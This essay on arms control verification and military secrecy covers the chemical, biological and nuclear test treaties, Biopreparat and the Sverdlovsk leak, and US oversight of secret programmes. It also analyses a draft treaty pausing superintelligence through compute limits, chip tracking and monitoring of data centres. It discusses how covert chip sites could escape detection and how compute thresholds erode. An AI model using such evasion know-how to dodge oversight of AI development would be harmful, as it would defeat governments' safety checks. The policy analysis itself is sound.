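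The inspectors' evidence made Syria's denials hard to believe but led to little punishment. Russia used its veto to end the inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government, and OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one member can demand a prompt visit to a suspicious site in another, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

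The chemical convention is still the better design, because it produced a verified result that the biological one could not. But the difference in results is partly due to the weapons themselves. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas a biological weapon can be grown from a small sample in the kind of fermenter used to make beer or vaccines. CBW Events argues that the biological convention also deserves some credit, since biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared. The prospect of inspections can also deter states from joining a treaty. North Korea has joined the biological convention, which has no power to inspect it, but not the chemical one.

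### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so checking sometimes required a visit to the site. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. The Soviet side worried that inspectors would spy, and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to believe that the Soviet Union could not easily cheat.

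Suppose each inspection has an independent 0.2 chance of exposing a secret test. The chance that n inspections all miss it is then 0.8^n, so three inspections catch the test with probability 0.49, and seven with probability 0.79.

Whether this is enough depends on the penalty. If a government gains 10 from a successful secret test and loses 20 when exposed, it can expect to gain 4 by cheating when there is one inspection. It can expect to lose about 5 when there are three, so three are enough to deter it. If it loses only 2 when exposed, it can still expect a small gain from cheating even with seven inspections. The figures are invented, and real inspectors would visit the most suspicious tremors instead of choosing at random. But the example shows how two governments could agree about the seismology and still want different numbers of inspections. Daley similarly calls both numbers political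 judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

Opponents of a ban also used uncertainty to argue against it. A tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. According to Daley, opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be and the consequences for a government that got caught.

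In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow left out underground tests and agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests everywhere else. The ban required no inspections because each side could detect violations by itself. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for nearly three decades.

Scientists from many countries later spent about 20 years working on better ways to detect underground tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted their ideas. The treaty is still not in force because the United States, China and several other states have not ratified it. This supports Panda's view that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

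### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty with fifteen articles. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute when it was called the Singularity Institute, had challenged Hibbard in 2003 to name one enforceable rule. The draft would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades, but would let people keep using existing AI. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus, and a technical body would run the inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

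The central limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their draft sets these thresholds:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers can train models freely.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
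- Above 10^24, training is illegal. Further training of models that already exist has a lower limit, 10^23.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because the same amount of computing produces more capable models over time.

One of the most serious objections to the plan is that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group the draft would leave unmonitored, would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After four more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days. Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually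 have to monitor people's home computers.

The draft therefore restricts research too. It would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips. Research on uses such as medical diagnosis would still be allowed. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, and the limits on computing cannot last long without it.

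### Finding the chips

Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored buildings. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

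Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones. This table combines estimates by Scher and colleagues with the H100's power consumption of 700 watts:

| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
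| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Hard below this size |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Very hard |

The largest data centers need big power lines and give off heat that satellites can see. Smaller sites are harder to find because sixteen chips use only about as much power as an electric shower, so governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews and protected whistleblowers. Some sales records will be wrong, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

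A covert site with 1,000 chips could pass the legal limit in 12 days, but that would not be enough training to produce a superintelligence. A training run a thousand times larger, closer to those of the leading companies, would take the same site about 32 years. Small covert sites are therefore mainly a danger if training comes to need much less computing power. A large declared data centre whose owner stops obeying the rules is a more urgent danger, because it could pass the limit in an afternoon. Occasional inspections would come too late, so the draft treaty requires continuous monitoring.

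### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to learn what it is being used for. Training usually moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could install slow connections that allow ordinary use but make large-scale training impractical. They could also rerun a sample of the jobs the owner has declared to see whether the results match. Chips that report reliably on their own use would make this easier, but Scher and colleagues think versions that can resist tampering by a state are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off.

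Cryptography might reduce the need to look at secrets. Lawfare describes ways for one country to run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. For instance, a company might prove that a training run stayed under the limit without showing anyone the model.

It is much harder to tell whether a finished model is doing something dangerous, because people can use the same model to answer customers' questions or to design a more powerful AI. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research for this to matter much. That assumption now looks doubtful, since OpenAI's chief scientist expects existing models to help produce breakthroughs within months. Models can also gain new abilities by using more computing power on each answer, which a limit on training does not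 restrict.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects that arms control works by counting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The draft avoids part of this problem by counting chips, which are physical objects. But chips, like centrifuges, are dual-use, so counting them does not show what they are used for.

### Daley's three warnings

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, examines a more modest treaty between the United States and China. It would require each side to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but would not limit their size. He draws three warnings from the history of arms control.

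The first problem is that the information inspectors need is mixed with secrets. To confirm the size of a training run, they may have to learn how many chips a site has, how the owner connects them and how often they fail. A rival could use the same facts to estimate how fast the country could expand its AI programme, or to choose what to sabotage. Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", which means they should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side confirm what the inspectors took away. He says nobody knows yet whether this would work against a determined state.

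Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying more effective. AI can combine a data centre's harmless-looking reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use to work out a company's development schedule. A government also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from records it hands over today. Improvements in monitoring technology may therefore make a government less willing to accept monitoring.

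The third warning is that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. As in 1963, opponents of a treaty can cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the treaty can't be verified. Daley thinks these problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying limits the inspectors' access, limited access leaves doubts, and politicians use the doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

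He proposes that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions, measuring what each method detects and what sensitive information it reveals. A good precedent is the 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, their governments ratified a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Ratification had been delayed partly by disagreements about measurement.

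### Refusals, outsiders and the use of force

A member suspected of violating the draft AI treaty has five days to explain itself. Another member can also request a challenge inspection, and the suspected member must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for some of the AI treaty's weakness.

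States that stay out are a bigger problem for a treaty pausing advanced AI development than for most treaties. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, but that treaty is still useful because it probably kept the number of nuclear states down. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty would fail if even one outsider built it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

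Their draft would deny outsiders advanced chips and the machines that make them, while members could keep using both under supervision. That would give most countries a strong reason to join for as long as members control the supply. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could prepare for this by installing switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, though the switches would also be a tempting target for hackers.

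As a last resort, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy, a member may sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres if there is credible evidence that the project is building superintelligence. The member must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. The draft has a clearer trigger than the sabotage proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, since an unapproved training run above 10^24 operations is a definite violation. It also gives the suspect a chance to prove its innocence first.

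An attack on a data centre could still start a war. Countries outside the treaty have made no promise not to retaliate, and some of them have nuclear weapons. A member whose data centre had just been destroyed might deny that the attack was justified. The attacker judges the evidence first, and the council reviews its decision only afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. Governments also make mistakes about evidence, as the United States and Britain did when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

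Scher and colleagues accept these dangers because they think the alternative is worse, and rivals might attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Their case depends on leaders coming to believe that superintelligence would threaten their own countries, whoever built it. Governments that believed this would have little reason to cheat and some reason to tolerate enforcement, but others would see the treaty as an attempt to keep them weak.

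### Starting with less

Few governments would accept all of this at once, so Scher and colleagues also describe how states might join in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital services. They would then set up secure communication channels, report their most consequential AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. After that they would negotiate limits and test the inspection methods, and only then bring the full treaty into force.

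The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles a small part of the second stage. A natural next step would be for them to notify each other of large training runs, which is close to Daley's modest treaty. This would help both sides avoid surprises without asking either to slow down, but a country that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to agree. Based on the record of arms control, AMC Insights (2026) also considers lighter checks the most feasible kind for AI.

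A delay before a treaty's limits apply gives states time to hide chips and lets models become more dangerous. Governments can reduce these risks by preparing now. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI agreements could become no worse than those that nuclear negotiators solved. He recommends building a partial inspection system early that governments could quickly extend if they later wanted a stricter treaty. Some of the industry now supports this kind of work. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

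## Limiting secret military programmes

Treaty inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, and a government breaking a treaty will try to hide the evidence. Every army has good reasons to keep some secrets, but secrecy can make a catastrophe more likely. It hides mistakes from outside experts and leads rivals to assume the worst. Legislators can't refuse to fund a project they haven't been told about, and officials can conceal an accident, even from the people it endangers.

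### How the United States hid the cost of the atomic bomb

The American government hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress as well as from Germany. In a memo to the secretary of war, his deputy Robert Patterson (1945) described how the department paid for it. The money came from two broad headings in the army's budget, the Corps of Engineers and "Expediting Production". In closed sessions, officials told a House subcommittee that a secret project was the reason these headings were so large, but did not explain what it was. The secretary had also spoken to the Speaker of the House and a few other leaders.

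The Manhattan Project employed so many people that members of Congress heard rumours of waste from their constituents. The War Department refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee visit the site in Washington State. In February 1945 Congressman Albert Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, recommended giving him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and letting four trusted members of Congress tour the two main sites. By then the project had cost $1.2 billion.

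Congress would probably have agreed to fund a race against Hitler. But the papers captured in Strasbourg had already shown that Germany was far from building a bomb, and hardly anyone in Congress knew enough to ask whether the Manhattan Project should continue. Even Truman did not receive a full briefing until 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

### Biopreparat

Soviet leaders decided to expand their biological weapons programme at about the time they agreed to ban such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the decision to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme, which had existed since 1928, became illegal when the convention took effect in 1975.

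Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, was one of the people behind the expansion. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and he wanted money to catch up. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), he probably argued that the American military would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. He supposedly said that the Communist Party's leaders would not pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

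Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which the government presented as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Together, Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had fully tested 13 agents. Its weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

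American deception may have fed Soviet suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army sent false information about American germ weapons to Soviet intelligence. After President Nixon gave up these weapons in 1969, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret programme. The White House found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the messages did not affect the Soviet Union's decision to expand its own programme. But Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme with him, considers distrust of Nixon's promise an important factor.

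Openness didn't remove that distrust. The United States let reporters watch it destroy its stocks, and in August 1972 it gave four Soviet officials a tour of its former weapons buildings. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. In any case, his government had already approved the expansion.

Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme from insiders. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Politburo documents prove that he knew about it, though Soviet officers also lied to him.

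President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992 and promised to end the programme, but left the same officers in charge. More defectors reported that the work was continuing. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but negotiations over the details had collapsed by 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg described them to Congress in 2014.

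### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed a leak from a military laboratory. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented evidence for the meat explanation in the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more proof. Meselson had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk for years, and his team went in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

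Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs what happened from an official list of 68 dead that the government used to compensate families, names and dates on gravestones, interviews with relatives, and notes on 42 autopsies. It tabulates 66 deaths from anthrax and 11 survivors.

The team then worked out where the victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 victims they could place, including survivors, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the laboratory to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died in villages up to 50 kilometres away.

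Five of the victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped from the laboratory on 2 April, and estimated the amount at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

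Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, told PBS Frontline that staff had forgotten to replace a filter. He thought hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That estimate seems far too high. At a factory downwind, between 1% and 2% of the workers caught anthrax. If everyone in Sverdlovsk had breathed in as much, the same rate would have produced at most 24,000 cases.

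The cover-up probably caused additional deaths. Most of the victims whose date of onset is known fell ill at least a week after the leak, so a prompt warning would have given doctors time to offer antibiotics to everyone downwind. The doctors had to identify the disease themselves, which they did on 11 April, and the authorities put up posters about bad meat. The false story also helped protect the weapons programme from foreign suspicion for years.

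### The American biodefence projects of 2001

Secret work can cause alarm even when its purpose is defensive. On 4 September 2001 Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed three American projects in the *New York Times*:

- In a project called Clear Vision, the CIA tried to obtain a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb that releases germs as a fine mist. When that failed, it built and tested a model without a fuse.
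- Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy, to show how easily terrorists could do the same.
- The Pentagon planned to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax, to see whether it would defeat the vaccine given to American soldiers.

The first two projects used harmless substitutes for germs. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons designed for hostile use and allows protective work, but it does not define defensive research. A country that wanted germ weapons might begin the same way, by building a bomblet and a factory and developing a more dangerous strain. Outsiders therefore have to judge the builders' intent, and secrecy hides most of the evidence.

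American experts disagreed about the law. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, called the secrecy unwise and the research "foolish, but not illegal". *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former government arms control lawyer, who thought officials were grossly misrepresenting the treaty. A European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done such work. The official also feared that other governments would find it easier to pass off weapons research as defence.

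Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke came close to proving the official's point. In the transcript published in FAS's *September 2001 News* (2001), she defends the American projects as purely defensive. When asked whether Russia's anthrax work also complied with the treaty, she says only that the United States is concerned about the spread of such technology.

Secrecy also weakened the American government's control over its own projects. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the germ factory to the White House, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on any of the programmes. The CIA replied that it had informed White House staff and the relevant congressional committees about its own work.

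A few weeks earlier, the United States had rejected the draft agreement on inspections for the biological convention. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the wish to keep projects like these secret was a significant reason, though Clarke denied it. If the officials were right, secrecy about projects meant to protect Americans from germ weapons helped to prevent inspections of laboratories in other countries.

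### What Congress is told

An American special access programme limits access more tightly than ordinary classification does. A 1987 law, set out as of August 2026 in the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, governs the Pentagon's programmes. The secretary of defense must report each year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses and to the subcommittees that handle defence spending. The report must briefly describe every programme, with its main milestones, its costs so far and its expected costs for the next five years or so. The secretary must also justify each new programme and wait 30 days after notifying the committees before starting it.

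The secretary can withhold information from these reports if including it would harm national security, which is called waived reporting. The secretary must then give the information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chair and the most senior opposition member of each committee. Including those on the subcommittees, at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress receive it. The waiver applies to the reports but not to the 30-day notice, so as the law is worded, the full committees should still learn that a new programme exists.

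Congress has closed several gaps in this system. In 2016 it extended similar duties to a less restricted kind of secret programme, though in an emergency the Pentagon can start one without waiting. In 2021, according to the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, Congress also barred defence and intelligence chiefs from limiting the defence committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction.

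A 2022 law covers secret programmes in parts of the government that older laws missed, including any that a president sets up directly. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* bars an agency from spending money on such a programme until it has briefed four people, the leaders of the two parties in each house. This spending rule is stricter than the Pentagon's, but even fewer people hear about the programme.

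### Where oversight has failed

In 1987 the Pentagon's missile defence agency began a secret project called TIMBER WIND to build a nuclear-powered rocket that could intercept missiles. The agency budgeted about $139 million for it over five years. *The TIMBER WIND Special Access Program* (1992), a report by the Department of Defense Inspector General, found that only about 100 people knew the agency had started the project, and that secrecy had limited debate about its safety, cost and feasibility. The agency's director hoped to have an engine ready in three to five years, but experts thought the technology needed 17.

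The auditors also concluded that the agency had never properly justified the extra secrecy, because scientists had discussed such rockets in public since the 1950s. Some officials had wanted to hide the project because the Soviet Union might see it as a breach of a treaty limiting missile defences. The auditors rejected this reason because American rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal violations of the law. They found no illegal or unsafe tests. The agency disputed their criticisms. Congress had discussed the project in classified parts of its defence bills, but the audit began only after a complaint from an outsider, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists.

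The A-12, a navy attack aircraft, was a special access programme from the start. In April 1990, after a major review, the defense secretary announced that he would continue the programme with fewer aircraft. He expected the A-12 to fly early the next year and identified no obstacle to completing development under the existing contract. On 31 May the navy ordered six aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors admitted that the A-12 was late, would cost more than they could afford and would not perform as promised. The government cancelled the programme in January 1991.

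Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists "excessive secrecy" among the causes of the aircraft programme's failure. But the Pentagon's budget staff had warned of overruns in August 1989. A navy inquiry found that the existing controls would have revealed the trouble if officials had used them properly, and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) agreed. Secrecy probably made the warning easier to ignore. The failure wasted money, but the same habits in a laboratory that handled engineered pathogens could do far more harm.

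### Ways to limit secrecy

The simplest reform is to notify more people. Congress could require the Pentagon to tell every member of one small committee about waived programmes, and the president could require every agency to report research that comes close to a treaty's limits. A former Clinton official admitted that someone should have had the job of checking whether the biodefence projects complied with the country's treaty promises. States can also notify each other. The inspection agreement that the United States rejected in 2001 would have required members to declare certain biodefence sites. But each extra person might leak the information, and legislators can do little with a secret they are not allowed to discuss with independent experts.

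Publishing budgets gives everyone a little information. The United States has published the total of its main intelligence budget every year since 2007, with no obvious harm. A spy would have learned little about how to build a bomb from Engel's rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, but might have learned that the project was enormous. Budgets are less useful for spotting dangerous work that is cheap, such as the Nevada germ factory.

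Independent reviewers with security clearances can examine a programme's design. Since 1960 a group of mostly academic scientists called JASON has advised the American government on secret technical questions. Reviewers like these might have told the missile defence agency in 1987 that its engine was more than a decade away. They need protection from the officials they criticise, because the government controls their clearances and contracts. They also have to be told that a programme exists.

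Exchange visits have a mixed record. The Soviet visitors of 1972 went home unimpressed. Alibek toured American sites in December 1991 and later wrote that the visit convinced him the United States had no germ weapons programme, though some of his colleagues reported the opposite. The most successful visits were part of American and European programmes that paid to convert Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian work. The foreigners who came to help could see what the laboratories were doing, but the Russian military did not let them into its own.

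Whistleblower protection encourages insiders to report wrongdoing without defecting. The U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs* requires the secrecy agreements it covers to let people inform Congress, or report lawbreaking to an authorised official. This alone does not stop a manager from ruining the career of someone who speaks up. An employee may also struggle to find a member of Congress cleared to hear about the programme, especially if the government does not admit that it exists.

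Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project, wanted to extend this protection to everyone through a plan he called societal verification. In a text published by the Los Alamos Study Group, he proposes that states which sign a disarmament treaty make it every citizen's right and duty to report suspected violations to an international authority. He thought instruments and inspectors alone would never be enough to verify a world without nuclear weapons.

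The exposure of Biopreparat supports Rotblat's plan, since Pasechnik revealed far more than satellites had, but he had to flee his country first. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A government cheating on a treaty is unlikely to honour a law that protects informers, so in a dictatorship the plan would probably need an offer of asylum abroad.

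Informers can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, and the United States used his story to justify invading Iraq in 2003. An international authority would have to check each report, ideally by sending inspectors, before any government acted on it.

### What governments can safely disclose

Some history also supports the opponents of openness. Leitenberg found that the Soviet programme learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a scientist in the American wartime programme. The books stressed spreading germs through the air. The Pentagon also carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets in 1962 and 1972, and the Soviet Union apparently copied them. Many American officials opposed declaring biodefence sites because they thought it would give enemies a "road map" to the country's weaknesses.

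A published result can be both useful and dangerous. When Russian scientists described their vaccine-resistant anthrax in a journal in 1997, they gave other laboratories an idea for a weapon, but also gave the Pentagon a reason to test its vaccine.

Governments can avoid much of this danger by disclosing facts about a programme without revealing how to copy its work. They can usually publish where a laboratory is, who runs it, roughly what it costs, what kind of research it does and which lawyers have approved it. They can show recipes, designs and lists of ineffective vaccines only to reviewers with security clearance. The same distinction applies to whistleblowers. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that his country had secretly developed new nerve agents. He later published the agents' chemical structures in a memoir, although the public could know about the programme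 without them.

The case for openness is clearest after an accident. To save lives in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet army only needed to tell doctors that anthrax had escaped on 2 April 1979 and that the wind was blowing south. That would have embarrassed the government and perhaps exposed its violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would not have helped anyone make a weapon.

Sometimes even the existence of a project needs to be secret. If spies have found a flaw in an enemy's missile system, announcing a programme to exploit it would prompt the enemy to fix it. Legislators and reviewers with security clearance can still oversee such work, and the government can publish the facts later. If the declassification date were fixed, officials would also know that they will eventually have to defend what they did.

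### Classified AI

The American rules on special access programmes apply equally to AI systems and aircraft. This leaves a gap in oversight, because Congress gets most of its information once a year, while developers can retrain or replace a model in weeks. A committee might approve a programme that uses a model to sort intelligence reports, then learn many months later that the same model was helping to choose targets, as the military's Maven system does.

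AI-specific rules are weaker for secret government work than for ordinary government work. In April 2025 the White House budget office told most federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but it exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department put its AI testing centre in charge of unclassified evaluations of security risks, which leaves classified evaluations mainly to the agencies that use the AI. Many safety researchers at the companies that supply the AI models also lack the clearance to see how the military uses them.

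A December 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A year later, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and report its findings. These requirements help legislators ask better questions, but they do not give any independent expert the right to test a classified model. Congress could grant that right by extending Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside AI companies to military projects. The evaluators would hold security clearances and would not work for the agency running the project.

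Outsiders know much less about China's secret AI work. The government announces a total for military spending each year with little detail, and the national legislature has never voted down a budget. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party. Outsiders learn most from the military's published purchasing documents. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024, and found that many of the suppliers were civilian companies and universities. The most sensitive projects presumably never appear in these notices, and China could stop publishing the notices.

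American planners have to guess at China's most advanced military AI, and Chinese planners face a similar problem with secret American programmes. Each side could safely publish the procedure its officers follow to approve an attack recommended by AI, since this would reveal nothing about how the model works. Inspectors and whistleblowers would then have a definite rule to check. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions, as Bessent described it after the Shenzhen summit, is too vague to check in this way.

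## Opposition to military uses, from scientists' refusals to campaigns for bans

Better oversight can make a secret weapons programme safer, but the army still gets its weapon. Anti-militarists want armies to have fewer dangerous programmes in the first place. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Military demand drives the most dangerous developments in technology.
2. Preparing for war makes wars and accidents more likely.
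3. The risk of catastrophe therefore falls when military demand falls.

### Does military demand create the danger?

The first premise fits nuclear and biological weapons well. No civilian customer wanted a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet biologists behind Biopreparat got funding by promising weapons.

AI is different because the companies developing it depend little on military money. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google's parent company spent roughly $90 billion that year on buildings and equipment, mostly for computing, so Google's entire contract would have covered about 0.2% of that. If every army stopped buying AI, the companies would still race each other for customers. Military demand has more influence on what people use AI for than on whether companies develop it, but it also gives governments a reason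 not to slow the companies down.

The evidence that preparing for war leads to war is mixed. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes in which the two sides had been in an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics pointed out that he had counted many pairs of countries in the two world wars as separate wars. Paul Diehl measured arms races differently in 1983 and found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. Even Wallace's figures would not prove that weapons cause wars, because governments also arm when they expect to fight.

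The premise is stronger for accidents, since an army can only have an accident with weapons it has. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and only a single switch kept one of them from exploding. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

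### Deterrence and one-sided restraint

Supporters of military strength reply that readiness for war has kept the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades and never went to war with each other. Deterrence is probably part of the reason, because both governments were plainly afraid of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. But the record is too short to show that deterrence is safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one.

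Another objection is that restraint by one side benefits the other. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for promises to respect its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had the codes to launch those weapons, so it may have given up less than it seems, but few governments will want to follow its example. *Global, selective, or both?*, an article on international cooperation over AI, notes that an American national commission similarly thought it too dangerous for the United States to give up autonomous weapons while its enemies did not. The article treats this as a classic security dilemma and concludes that only global agreements can prevent an arms race.

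These are good objections to disarming unilaterally, but an anti-militarist can ask for less. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* accepts that a state may keep an army to protect people's basic rights, but argues that the state must still justify how it prepares for war. The paper draws on the philosopher Harry van der Linden, who says states should prepare in ways that minimise the risk of starting an unjust war or fighting a war unjustly. A government could follow this rule by keeping its tanks but refusing to buy a system that launches missiles before anyone can check whether a warning of attack is real.

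The anti-militarist conclusion therefore needs to be narrower. Lower demand for weapons that are prone to accidents or hard to control should reduce the risk, especially if rivals cut back too. A general fall in one country's military spending might reduce the risk or tempt an aggressor.

### Scientists and engineers who refused

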